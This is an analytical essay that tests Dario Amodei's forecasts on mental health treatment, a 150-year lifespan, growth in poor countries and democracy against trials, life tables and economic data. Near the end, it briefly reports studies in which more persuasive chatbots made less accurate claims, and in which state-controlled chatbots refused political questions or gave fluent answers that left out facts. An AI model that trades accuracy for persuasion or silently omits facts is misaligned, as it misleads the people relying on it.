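In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to use Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, or to join a waiting list. Therabot users improved more in all three conditions (Psychiatric News, *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, 2025). They also said they could trust it about as much as a human professional (Dartmouth, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, 2025).

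After eight weeks, users with depression had improved by an average of 7.9 points on a 27-point scale, while people on the waiting list had improved by 4.2. More than half of the users' improvement might therefore have happened anyway. The remaining 3.7 points are a worthwhile benefit, but some of that may come from the attention and hope that any treatment provides. Researchers would have to compare Therabot directly with therapists to find out whether it is as good.

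The trial also provides little evidence about ordinary chatbots. Therabot's developers trained it on established methods of therapy, and staff checked its conversations for safety. Heinz and colleagues warn that nobody has trained or tested existing companion chatbots to treat clinical illness. If Therabot's results hold up, it may mainly help people who cannot find or afford a therapist. Wider access to an existing treatment could relieve a great deal of suffering within a few years, but it would not be a cure.

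### What a cure would mean

Psychiatrists usually speak of remission rather than cure, meaning that the symptoms have largely gone, because many patients relapse. They diagnose most disorders from symptoms, since no blood test or scan can confirm them. The American diagnostic manual requires at least five of nine symptoms for major depression, including low mood or loss of interest. That allows 227 combinations, and two patients may have only one symptom in common. If depression is several illnesses, each may need its own cure.

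Amodei expects mental illness to involve both faulty biochemistry and problems in the brain's network as a whole. He is much less sure about conditions that seem to be built into the brain's structure, such as psychopathy and some intellectual disabilities. He says less about causes outside the brain. A drug might ease the depression of someone who is lonely, bereaved or in debt, but it would not remove the cause. Very effective treatment for many patients would be an enormous achievement, and it is a more plausible forecast than a cure for most mental illness.

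### Biological freedom

Some of Amodei's hopes go beyond curing disease. One is "biological freedom", in which people would have full control over their weight, appearance, reproduction and other biological processes. He sees this as continuing the past 70 years of advances in birth control, fertility treatment and weight management. He also hopes people will get relief from everyday mental problems such as anxiety, drowsiness or a quick temper, and feel inspiration, compassion or joy more often.

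This has come closest to happening with weight. In a major trial of semaglutide, one of the GLP-1 drugs that reduce appetite, people lost about 15% of their weight in 68 weeks. A year after they stopped taking it, they had regained two-thirds of the weight they had lost. Control of this kind lasts only as long as the treatment, so it depends on price and side effects as well as on discovery.

Amodei wants everyone to be able to choose what they become, but some of these technologies would let other people choose for them. Parents who select an embryo decide for a child who cannot be asked. Adults might also feel pressure to take a safe drug that improved concentration if most of their office took it, since those who preferred not to could fall behind. Amodei acknowledges that screening embryos for complex traits will be controversial, but guesses that most people would support it for severe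 mental illness.

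## The forecast of a doubled human lifespan

Amodei's most radical medical forecast is a human lifespan of about 150 years. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 years to about 75, so he thinks a compressed twenty-first century could double it again. He concedes that slowing ageing is a different task from preventing early deaths, but he trusts the long-run trend because smooth trends in complex systems usually combine many different factors. He also cites drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and turtles that live for 200 years. In January 2025, according to a news story reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, he called a doubling "not at all crazy" if one believes it would otherwise take a century.

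Whether 150 is "on trend" depends on whether one projects the same proportional increase or the same number of added years. Life expectancy nearly doubled when it went from 40 to 75, but that was a gain of 35 years, and another 35 would bring it only to 110. The starting point matters too. American life expectancy rose from 49 to 77 over the century, a gain of just over half. Galambos, Li and colleagues (2025) put world life expectancy at 32 years in 1900 and 71 today, more than double.

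Amodei also switches between life expectancy, which is an average, and maximum lifespan, the oldest age anyone reaches. Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died at 122, had the longest human life on record. If life expectancy were 150, the average person would live 28 years longer than she did.

### Where the extra years came from

Statisticians calculate life expectancy with a life table. They take 100,000 imaginary babies, apply a single year's death rates to them at every age, and work out how long they would live on average. The 2024 figures below come from *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026).

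| United States | 1900–1902 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Babies who die before their first birthday | About 1 in 8 | About 1 in 180 |
| People who reach 65 | About 41% | 84% |
| Life expectancy at birth | 49.2 years | 79.0 years |
| Further years expected at age 65 | 11.9 | 19.7 |

Since 1900, American life expectancy at birth has risen by 30 years, but remaining life expectancy at 65 has risen by only eight. If Americans under 65 had today's death rates and those over 65 had the rates of 1900, life expectancy at birth would be about 72. So about 23 of the 30 years came from preventing deaths before 65, largely through clean water, vaccines and antibiotics.

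Preventing early deaths can add little more to life expectancy. If no American died before 65, life expectancy would be 84.7 years, less than six years above its present level. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (2025), Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas forecast much slower gains for people born between 1939 and 2000 in rich countries than for earlier generations. They link more than half of the slowdown to death rates under age five, which had less and less room to fall.

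### Two ways to reach 150

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that an adult's risk of dying rises exponentially with age. In modern populations it doubles about every eight years:

yearly risk at age *x* = *A* × 2^(*x*/8)

where *A* is a constant that differs between populations. American death rates fit this pattern quite well. In 2024, 387 of every 100,000 people aged 45 to 54 died, and 4,264 of every 100,000 aged 75 to 84, according to Xu, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality in the United States, 2024*. That is an elevenfold rise in 30 years, or a doubling every 8.7.

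The law explains why curing one disease would add little to life expectancy. Cancer causes about 20% of American deaths. A cure would cut the risk of dying by roughly a fifth, and the normal rise in risk with age would cancel that out in 8 × log₂(1/0.8) = 2.6 years. People saved from cancer at 80 still have the heart, brain and immune system of an 80-year-old. In *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, Olshansky puts the gain from curing cancer at about three years. He estimates that curing all fatal diseases would raise life expectancy to about 90. Even complete success with the diseases on Amodei's list would therefore leave life expectancy about 60 years short of 150.

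Halving the risk of death at every age postpones death by about eight years. Adding 75 years would take about 9.4 halvings (75/8), or cutting the risk by a factor of roughly 660. A person of 80 would then be less than half as likely to die within a year as an American schoolchild is now. This calculation assumes that the risk keeps doubling about every eight years, even at ages nobody has reached. Some demographers think it levels off after about 105, at roughly 50% a year. If they are right, a cut of about 40-fold would be enough, which is still far more than medicine has achieved for adults.

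Slowing ageing makes the risk of death rise more slowly with age. If the body aged at half speed, the risk would double every 16 years instead of every eight, which would lengthen life almost as much as a 660-fold cut in risk. The table applies this to a population in which 80-year-olds have a yearly risk of 4.3%, close to the American figure.

| Age when ageing slows to half speed | Average age at death without treatment | Average age at death with treatment |
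|---|---|---|
| Birth | 81 | 147 |
| 30 | 82 | 118 |
| 50 | 83 | 102 |
| 65 | 85 | 95 |

Amodei's figure is therefore arithmetically reasonable for children born after such a treatment exists. For people already 65 to live to 150 on average, a treatment would have to stop their ageing altogether or reverse some of the damage they have already accumulated. Slower ageing might also lengthen the years of illness. Galambos and colleagues report that Americans spend an average of 12.4 years in poor health, which would become about 25 years if every stage of life took twice as long.

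### Olshansky's limits

S. Jay Olshansky, a professor of public health at the University of Illinois Chicago, has argued since 1990 that life expectancy would level off at around 85 unless medicine could slow ageing. In October 2024, the month Amodei published his essay, Olshansky and three colleagues published a test of this prediction in the journal *Nature Aging*. They examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Italy, Switzerland, Sweden, Spain, Hong Kong and the United States.

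UIC's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* reports that life expectancy in the longest-lived populations rose by an average of six and a half years. It would have risen by almost nine at three years per decade, the pace that Olshansky and colleagues call radical life extension. Gains slowed nearly everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong. On average, 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born in these populations can expect to reach 100. Even in Hong Kong, the figures are only 12.8% and 4.4%. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports the researchers' calculation that, under radical life extension, about a fifth of Japanese women would live past 120 and 6% would reach 150.

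*Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports that raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would require a 9.5% cut in death rates, and raising women's from 88 to 89 would require a 20.3% cut. The figure for men is close to the roughly 8% that the Gompertz law implies for one year. The figure for women is more than twice as high, so it probably depends on details of the researchers' model.

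These results weaken Amodei's appeal to the trend, because the trend had been slowing for three decades when he cited it. They provide little evidence about whether a drug could slow ageing, since nobody in these countries was taking one known to do so. Olshansky himself says ageing is modifiable and calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall".

Several researchers accepted the data but objected to the title, which describes radical life extension in this century as implausible. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research to defeat ageing, said the paper gave no basis for ruling out the necessary breakthroughs. Mark Hamalainen of the Longevity Biotech Fellowship said it was right about what the current approach to research could achieve, but left out the possibility of changing that approach. Matt Kaeberlein, a biologist of ageing, agreed that without such breakthroughs people would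 probably live to 120 or 130 at most, with an average lifespan of about 100.

Steven Austad, a biologist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, bet Olshansky in 2000 that someone already alive would reach 150. In *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, Austad said the paper changed nothing, since both men had always agreed that he could win only with a breakthrough against ageing, probably by the middle of the century. Amodei's forecast depends on a similar breakthrough that would come in the twenty-first century even without powerful AI, which would then bring it forward. That breakthrough would have to be larger, because Austad wins if one person reaches 150, whereas Amodei predicts that lifespan as the norm.

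Little money has gone into the biology of ageing, which is one point in favour of Amodei's forecast. In 2024 America's National Institute on Aging devoted less than 10% of its budget to this field and over half to neuroscience. Because the field has few researchers, it may have more easy discoveries left than cancer research does.

### Rats, mice and tortoises

Amodei doesn't name the rat drugs or cite a study of them, and published results in rats only weakly support his claim. The best-established way to lengthen a rat's life by 25 to 50% is to feed it much less, not to give it a drug. In 2012 researchers reported that a carbon molecule dissolved in olive oil had nearly doubled the lifespan of rats, but they had given it to only six animals, and a later study in mice found no benefit.

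The evidence from mice is much better, because the National Institute on Aging pays three laboratories to test each compound independently. According to Galambos and colleagues, this programme has found twelve compounds since 2002 that significantly lengthen median lifespan in males or females, though rarely in both. One is rapamycin, which transplant patients take to suppress their immune systems. In 2009 the laboratories reported that rapamycin raised by 14% in females and 9% in males the age at which 90% of mice had died, although treatment began at an age equivalent to about 60 in people. Higher doses have since extended lifespan further. In 2025 researchers in Cologne combined rapamycin with trametinib, a cancer drug, and lengthened both median and maximum lifespan by roughly 30%.

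Amodei's range of 25 to 50% is defensible for the best drug combinations in mice. Even if people responded equally well, American life expectancy would rise from 79 to between 99 and 119, still short of double. People may well respond less than mice do. Changes to single genes in the insulin signalling pathway can double the life of a roundworm, but similar changes extend the lives of mice much less. People with Laron syndrome, an inherited resistance to growth hormone that affects the same pathway, get less cancer and diabetes, but nobody has shown that they live unusually long.

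Blagosklonny (2021) is more hopeful. In *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, he argues that animals have no fixed maximum lifespan, since rapamycin, restricted diets and genetic changes all raise it, and that the human record has not risen because doctors treat diseases one at a time. *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings*, however, cites an analysis of blood markers suggesting that the body would lose its ability to recover at some age between 120 and 150, even in ideal conditions. That analysis extrapolates from people who were ageing normally, so it cannot rule out a treatment that changes how people age.

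Amodei is right that some animals live far longer than humans. Bowhead whales, which are mammals, can probably live for more than 200 years. In some turtles and in naked mole-rats, the risk of death barely rises with age, as *Natural killer cell-based senotherapy* notes. These animals show that a 200-year life is biologically possible. But their longevity evolved over millions of years and involves the whole body, and a treatment would have to produce something similar in adults whose bodies developed differently.

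### Treatments tested in people

The most ambitious approach to reach patients is partial reprogramming. The Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka discovered four genes that can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic one. The resulting cell no longer does its old job and may form tumours. Partial reprogramming aims to stop the process earlier, so that a nerve cell, for example, becomes younger but remains a nerve cell. In 2020 researchers at Harvard used three of the genes to regrow damaged optic nerves in mice and restore some of their vision.

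Life Biosciences, a Boston company, is testing the method in people with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. A virus carries the three genes into cells at the back of the eye, according to Ledford (2026), in *World-first*. The genes are active only while the patient takes an antibiotic. The company announced its first treatment in June 2026. By October it had treated three people with no sign of serious harm, and two showed early signs of better vision, according to Park (2026), in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*. A safety board then approved tripling the dose for the next group, the Chinese outlet 红星新闻 reported in *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功* (2026).

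Results from three patients, with no comparison group, cannot show that the treatment works, especially as people often do better on vision tests with practice. Even if it works, it may repair nerves without slowing aging. Kaeberlein considers the eye a sensible place to start because a mistake there is less likely to kill the patient. The company's chief scientific officer told Ledford that the company was not yet trying to rejuvenate the whole body.

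Evidence on the older drugs remains limited. In a trial published in 2025, healthy adults took low weekly doses of rapamycin or a placebo for 48 weeks, which is much too short to measure an effect on lifespan. The drug did not reduce the fat around their organs, the trial's main measure, though women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue and reported less pain.

Metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, did not clearly lengthen life in the American mouse programme. Researchers have planned a trial called TAME to test whether the drug delays several diseases of old age in about 3,000 people without diabetes. They had not launched it by August 2025, and it is planned to take six years, which would be most or all of the 5 to 10 years in Amodei's forecast.

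### Why a younger reading may not mean slower ageing

Amodei guesses that the most important missing tool is a reliable biomarker, a measure of how fast someone is ageing. With one, researchers could test a drug in months instead of waiting for people to die. The best-known candidates are epigenetic clocks, which estimate age from chemical tags on DNA. Steve Horvath published an influential one in 2013. It uses 353 sites in the genome, and its estimate was within about four years of the person's true age for half of the samples he tested.

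Predicting age is easier than measuring what causes aging. Grey hair also predicts age, but dyeing it does not make anyone live longer. A drug might change the tags that a clock measures without repairing the underlying damage. Amodei anticipates this problem by asking for a "non-Goodhart-able" biomarker, a reference to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to improve it.

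A drug can improve a marker of good health and still harm patients. People with more HDL, or "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, so Pfizer developed torcetrapib, which raised HDL by about 70%. In a trial of about 15,000 people, more died in the group taking the drug than in the control group, and Pfizer abandoned it in 2006.

Clocks can also give different results. In a two-year trial, 220 healthy adults ate their usual diet or tried to cut their calories by a quarter. By one clock, the dieters seemed to age 2 to 3% more slowly, but two others showed no effect. Nobody can say which clock was right without knowing how long the participants will live.

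To validate a clock, researchers would need to check that it correctly ranks several treatments with known effects on lifespan. They could do this in mice, which live for two or three years. No treatment is known to slow ageing in people, so the first validation in people must include a long trial. This is also why the FDA has no surrogate endpoint for ageing in general.

Such a trial could last five years rather than a lifetime. If a drug halved the speed of ageing in 65-year-olds from the first day, about 6.4% of them would die within five years, compared with 7.1% of an untreated group. Detecting that difference reliably would take around 18,000 people in each group, or about 8,000 if the participants were 75. That is expensive but possible, and AI might help find markers that reveal the effect sooner.

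Before the late 2050s, nobody could confirm that people can live to 150, because the oldest person alive in 2026 is about 117. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that medicine might double the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years he forecasts without anyone knowing it yet.

### Escape velocity

Amodei suggests that a lifespan of 150 years might let people reach "escape velocity", giving most of those alive today enough time to live as long as they want. He adds that there is no guarantee this is biologically possible. The idea goes back to *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004). A person normally has a little less life left each year. If medicine improved fast enough to add at least a year of remaining life every year, then on average that person would never get closer to death.

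Under the Gompertz law, a person's risk of dying rises by about 9% with each year of age. To hold that risk steady as the person ages, medicine would have to cut the death rate at any given age by about 8% a year, indefinitely. Between 2023 and 2024, American death rates fell by 2.0% at ages 65 to 74 and 1.9% at ages 75 to 84. Progress would need to be about four times as fast, well below the tenfold speed-up Amodei expects in biology. This comparison understates the difficulty, because some of the recent decline came from the end of the pandemic and because treating one disease after another brings diminishing gains.

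In de Grey's argument, people could reach 150 through a series of treatments, as long as each one arrives before the previous one stops being enough. A 65-year-old whose ageing slowed to half speed would gain about ten years on average, and might live to receive a better treatment, which could then keep them alive until a third.

The greatest difficulty would come after about age 120, when people began to suffer from kinds of damage that no doctor had seen. More intelligence could help researchers anticipate some of it, but short-lived animals might not develop the same problems, and researchers could not study 130-year-old patients until people had lived that long.

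## Health and economic growth in poor countries

Income per head is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Amodei writes that it would be a "terrible moral failure" for AI to enrich the rich world while doing little for the poor one. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and suggests aiming for developing countries to be substantially healthier by then than rich countries are today. His "dream scenario" for their economies is 20% annual growth, with half coming from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology.

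### Delivering medicines and vaccines

Smallpox, whose eradication Amodei takes as a precedent, was an unusually easy target. It infected only humans, nearly every patient had a visible rash, and one dose of a heat-resistant vaccine gave lasting protection. Health workers could find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it. The last natural case occurred in 1977.

Polio is hard to detect because only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis. The virus can spread widely before anyone notices, and children need several doses of vaccine. Amodei wrote in 2024 that there were fewer than 100 cases a year. Afghanistan and Pakistan recorded 12 cases of wild polio in 2023 but 99 in 2024, and strains descended from the oral vaccine paralysed more than 200 people elsewhere that year. Amodei expects AI to improve the models that guide vaccination campaigns. Better models could help vaccinators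 decide where to go, but violence and official restrictions in Afghanistan and Pakistan have kept them from reaching some children.

Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, the World Health Organization estimated. Africa accounts for 95% of malaria deaths, according to allAfrica's *Five Years On From First Vaccine, Fight Against Malaria Sees Progress* (2026). The two vaccines now in use each require four doses and their protection fades, so Amodei hopes for one that works after a single dose.

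Existing tools already achieve a lot where people get them. Malawi's malaria cases fell from about 2.4 million in the first half of 2025 to 1.8 million in the same period of 2026, which officials credit partly to bed nets (allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026)). In Burkina Faso, malaria deaths fell by 44% between 2024 and 2025, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). Xinhua's *Malaria kills 122 in Namibia as cases top 122,000* (2026) reports that Namibia had more than 122,000 cases by September 2026, and that its last campaign to spray homes against mosquitoes reached only about 40% of targeted households, short of its 85% goal.

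If a treatment protects 90% of recipients and reaches 40% of the population, it protects 36% of the population. A perfect treatment with the same reach would protect 40%, while extending the existing one to 85% of people would protect about 77%. A new invention helps most when it also makes delivery easier, as a single-dose vaccine would.

Amodei also suggests attacking the mosquitoes that spread disease, which would take one or a few central actions instead of millions of individual treatments. One method infects mosquitoes with a bacterium that stops them from passing on a disease, and it cut dengue cases by 77% in a randomised trial in Yogyakarta, Indonesia.

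A gene drive could go further. A mosquito normally passes a given gene to half of its offspring, but a gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. If one mosquito in 1,000 carried a drive that did its carriers no harm, about 64% of the population would carry it ten generations later. In 2018 researchers in London wiped out caged populations of malaria mosquitoes within 11 generations, using a drive that makes females sterile. But a single government can easily stop this kind of work, as Burkina Faso's military government did in August 2025 when it shut down a project that had released genetically modified mosquitoes as a step towards gene drives.

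The history of HIV drugs shows how ambitious Amodei's timetable is. Effective combinations appeared in 1996 and cost more than $10,000 a year per patient. In 2001 an Indian manufacturer offered them for about $350, and within a few years rich countries were paying for treatment on a large scale. Even so, treatment did not reach half of the world's people with HIV until about 2016. Amodei's forecast would require new treatments to spread two to four times as fast.

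The HIV effort also relied on aid. The American government closed its main aid agency, USAID, in 2025. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, estimated that global aid for health fell by 21% that year, to $39 billion. AI might make medicines much cheaper, but somebody would still have to pay for nurses, clinics and refrigerators.

### Trials of AI in clinics and schools

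AI could also do the work of experts where they are scarce, and it is spreading faster than earlier technologies. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), the steam engine took about 80 years to reach poorer countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. If the delay halved again, AI would take ten years, the upper end of Amodei's range. Middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But only 0.7% of internet users in low-income countries had adopted it by April 2025, compared with nearly 25% in high-income countries.

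The best evidence on medical care comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide much of Kenya's primary care. Penda gave some of its officers an AI system that checks their notes and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that officers with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

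A later trial did not clearly show that fewer errors led to healthier patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the AI. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the AI and 2.0% of other patients. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the researchers found 23% lower odds of failure with the AI, but this could be due to chance. Officers with the AI wrote better notes and treatment plans, at a cost of four cents per patient.

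Since nearly everyone recovered anyway, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Reliably detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take at least 11,000 patients per group, and this trial had about 4,700. The officers also ignored much of the advice. Experts judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 serious warnings to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, but the officers fully followed only about 20%.

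In Nigeria, secondary-school pupils used a chatbot under teachers' guidance in a six-week after-school programme. Their overall test scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations relative to pupils outside the programme, enough to move an average pupil to about the 62nd percentile. On the ordinary school exam, the gain was 0.21 standard deviations. The other pupils had no extra lessons, so some of the improvement may have come from the additional teaching rather than the chatbot.

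This study and five others, covering five countries in all, found an average gain of 0.12 standard deviations. The World Bank equates that to more than half a year of schooling, partly because pupils in many poor countries learn so little in a normal year. In one of the studies, in Turkey, pupils who had used an ordinary chatbot without safeguards did worse after losing access to it than pupils who had never had it.

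The World Bank also describes several other projects.

| Country | AI tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | Maths tutor that works by text message, used for an hour a week over eight months | Scores rose by 0.36 standard deviations, for about $5 per pupil |
| Bangladesh | Screening for an eye disease caused by diabetes | Clinics screened 39.5% more patients a day |
| Rwanda | Instant AI reading of eye scans, compared with delayed reading by people | Patients followed up referrals 30.1% more often |
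| Kenya | Business advice over WhatsApp | Stronger businesses did better and weaker ones did worse |

Researchers identified nearly 10,000 studies of AI in health in March 2026, but only 17 measured how a frontline tool affected patients' health, or the quality or cost of care, in a poor setting.

### The arithmetic of 20% growth

Amodei says that growth of 20% a year would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in 5 to 10 years. China's was about $13,000 in 2024. The table starts from his figure of $2,000 per head for the region and assumes that its population grows by 2.5% a year.

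| Growth | Income per head after 5 years | Income per head after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a year per head | $5,000 | $12,400 |
| 20% a year in total | $4,400 | $9,700 |
| 10% a year in total | $2,850 | $4,050 |
| 4.9% a year in total | $2,250 | $2,500 |

If the 20% is growth per head, the region nearly reaches China's level in ten years but is still far below it after five. If it is growth in total GDP, as Amodei writes, the region takes about 12 years.

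He also says this growth would lift much of the rest of the developing world above the present American income of $75,000 per person. Ten years of 20% growth multiplies income by 6.2, so a country would have to start at about $12,100 to reach that level. India, at about $2,700, would reach less than $17,000. Adjusting for India's lower prices raises its starting point to roughly $11,000 and makes the claim nearly right, so Amodei may have been using price-adjusted figures.

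Investment is a more serious obstacle. In Jones and Tonetti's model, capital wears out at 5% a year and is worth 2.5 times yearly output. To make its capital grow by 20% a year, a country would have to invest (20 + 5) × 2.5 = 62.5% of its output. China invested about 45% at its peak. If AI doubled the output from each machine and building, the required share would fall to about 31%, so the dream scenario needs either a very large improvement of that kind or a lot of foreign money. *The Narrowing Path* (Goldberg and Ruta, 2026) reports that foreign direct investment in emerging markets fell from $731 billion in 2019 to $435 billion in 2023.

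The 4.9% in the table is the World Bank's most optimistic estimate of developing countries' potential growth in the 2020s, up from 4.1% without AI. The Bank's announcement, *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), suggests that AI could let these countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, which sounds much closer to Amodei's forecast. But an extra 0.8 percentage points a year would make their economies only about 8% larger after ten years than they would be without AI. The estimate assumes current rates of adoption, however, so it does not show what powerful AI could do.

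### East Asia and the AI finance minister

Amodei cites East Asia as a precedent for fast growth, since several economies there grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century. He credits human planners who pulled "a few key levers", such as promoting exports and refusing to depend on natural resources. He thinks "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might do as well or better. Even if income per head grew by 10% a year, sub-Saharan Africa would take almost 20 years to reach China's present level.

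Good planning was only part of the explanation. Goldberg and Ruta argue that exports mattered mainly because large foreign markets let firms grow and buy modern machines, demanding customers pushed them to improve quality, and trade agreements committed governments to reform. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) emphasises that officials in South Korea and Taiwan were independent enough to resist capture by business but had built close ties to companies over decades. AI might make officials harder to bribe, for example by checking contracts, but it isn't obvious how it would create trust between officials and companies.

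Amodei acknowledges that corruption and poverty reinforce each other, and he doesn't think governments should hand economic policy over to an AI. The AI would therefore be an adviser, and leaders who profit from bad policy could ignore it. Even with good advice, a finance minister may be unable to collect a tax from the president's relatives.

AI can still help officials who want to govern well. Kenya's courts use it to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to mediators, and Brazilian models predict which local governments are most likely to be corrupt, so auditors can visit those first. Such tools could add to growth, but adding ten percentage points a year through better decisions alone would far exceed anything they have achieved so far.

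### Automation and late industrialisation

Automation may also stop poor countries from growing as East Asia did, by attracting factories with low wages. Suppose sewing a jacket takes two hours, and workers earn $1 an hour in a poor country and $20 in a rich one. A buyer saves $38 per jacket by having it sewn in the poor country. If a machine could sew it anywhere for $3, the buyer would save only $1 by using the poor country's workers, and shipping could easily use that up. Factories would have little reason to move there, and workers would lose the jobs that are usually their first step out of farming.

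This has barely begun in clothing and textiles. Goldberg and Ruta report that robots could technically replace 64% of textile jobs, but the industry uses only 0.35 robots per million hours of labour, compared with 10.8 in car making. Studies disagree on whether automation has reduced imports from poor countries so far. Goldberg and Ruta consider tariffs and the rivalry between America and China more immediate threats.

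Manufacturing was already becoming a harder route to growth before powerful AI. Rodrik (2026), in *How I Became a Manufacturing Skeptic*, points out that Mexico's manufactured exports have grown more than tenfold since 1994 while its overall productivity has declined. Modern factories need skills and technology that poor countries lack, and they employ few people. Rodrik estimates that 1.5 billion of the developing world's two billion workers have jobs that don't require a university education or face international competition, such as subsistence farming, street selling and food service. He wants governments to make local services more productive, partly with AI tools adapted to these workers. Research he cites attributes India's rapid growth more to consumer services, such as shops and hotels, than to software exports.

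Others doubt that services can replace factories. Addis Fortune's *Manufacturing-led export strategies still make sense* defends export manufacturing and notes that skilled, tradable service industries employed less than 2.5% of India's workers in 2024. Those industries are also exposed to AI. On one large freelance platform, work outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, though the World Bank also cites studies in which AI increased outsourcing or had no measurable effect.

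Amodei could reply that if exports mattered because firms learned from them, AI might teach those firms directly. He also expects new technology to spread through ordinary markets, as mobile phones did in Africa. Know-how could plausibly spread in these ways, but a country must still earn foreign currency to buy machines, and its firms need customers who can afford their products. Phones are also a mixed precedent, because Rethink Priorities finds that the Kenyan mobile-money service M-Pesa reduced poverty but sees much weaker evidence that it affected national productivity.

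### Food and climate

Amodei hopes for a second Green Revolution, like the improvements in seeds and fertiliser that raised harvests in the twentieth century. AI could speed up the breeding of crops that survive heat and drought. AI weather forecasts already help farmers. In the Indian state of Telangana, they led some farmers to spend up to a third more on their crops, while others saved as much as $560. More food per worker would reduce hunger but wouldn't give everyone a job. *What can poor countries sell in the AI age* observes that workers have historically left farms as farming became more productive.

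Climate change threatens poor countries most, and Amodei expects AI to make clean energy and carbon removal cheaper. Low-income countries already suffer three times as many natural disasters per unit of area as rich ones. AI also uses a lot of electricity, so its net effect on emissions depends partly on how quickly clean power replaces coal and gas.

### The opt-out problem

Amodei worries that some people may refuse what AI offers, creating a vicious circle in which those least able to make good decisions reject the technology that would help them decide better, and fall further behind. He thinks it would be wrong to force them to use it. He expects the problem to fade, because people usually adopt useful technologies when the choice is their own, whereas technologies like nuclear power are blocked by collective decisions.

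Golden Rice supports Amodei's distinction between individual choices and collective decisions. Scientists engineered it to prevent vitamin A deficiency, which can blind children, and in 2024 a Philippine court stopped farmers from growing it commercially. But individuals also refuse health measures. Namibia's health ministry found that households declined to have their homes sprayed with insecticide.

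Accepting AI can also widen the gap. In the Kenyan business project, the weaker owners did worse after using the chatbot because they were more likely to follow generic suggestions that didn't suit their businesses. The stronger owners asked for more specific advice and applied it better. A more capable AI might notice which owners needed different advice, which would help them more than persuading them to use AI.

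## Democracy, courts and individual rights

Amodei concedes that nothing in the technology favours democracy. American policymakers once believed that trade would make China more liberal as it grew richer, and many people expected the internet to weaken dictators, but neither happened. Research in China supports his worry that AI surveillance will help autocrats. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

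Amodei's hopes for freedom within countries therefore depend on democracies leading in AI. He proposes a coalition that would secure the supply of advanced chips, keep them from adversaries, and use its lead to gain military superiority and to offer AI's benefits to countries that support it. His June 2026 version of the proposal would also require members to reject AI-powered repression and protect civil liberties at home. A democracy could improve its own courts and services without the coalition, but his hope that AI will favour democracy everywhere depends on it.

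### Free information and help for dissidents

If democracies lead in AI, Amodei expects better health, education and mental well-being to reduce support for authoritarian leaders. Richer countries are more often democratic, but the same historical causes may explain both their wealth and their democracy. In *Income and Democracy* (2008), Daron Acemoglu and colleagues compared each country with its own past and found no evidence that rising income made countries more democratic.

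He also thinks free information has a good chance of undermining dictators. Suppose 70% of a city's people would join a protest if they expected half the city to turn out. If they each expect only 20% to come, they all stay at home, and censorship keeps them from learning that they are wrong. Amodei imagines an AI adviser in everyone's pocket that dictators cannot block. It would be better than any human at the tactics of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević.

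AI can already change political opinions, for better or worse. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that a short conversation with GPT-4 weakened people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the effect lasted at least two months. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This gives propagandists, who don't mind errors, an advantage over people who only want to correct lies.

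Governments can also control what chatbots tell people. Since 2023 China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 political questions about China, and reported in 2026 that DeepSeek refused 36% of them, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. A fluent answer that leaves out important facts is harder for users to notice than a refusal.

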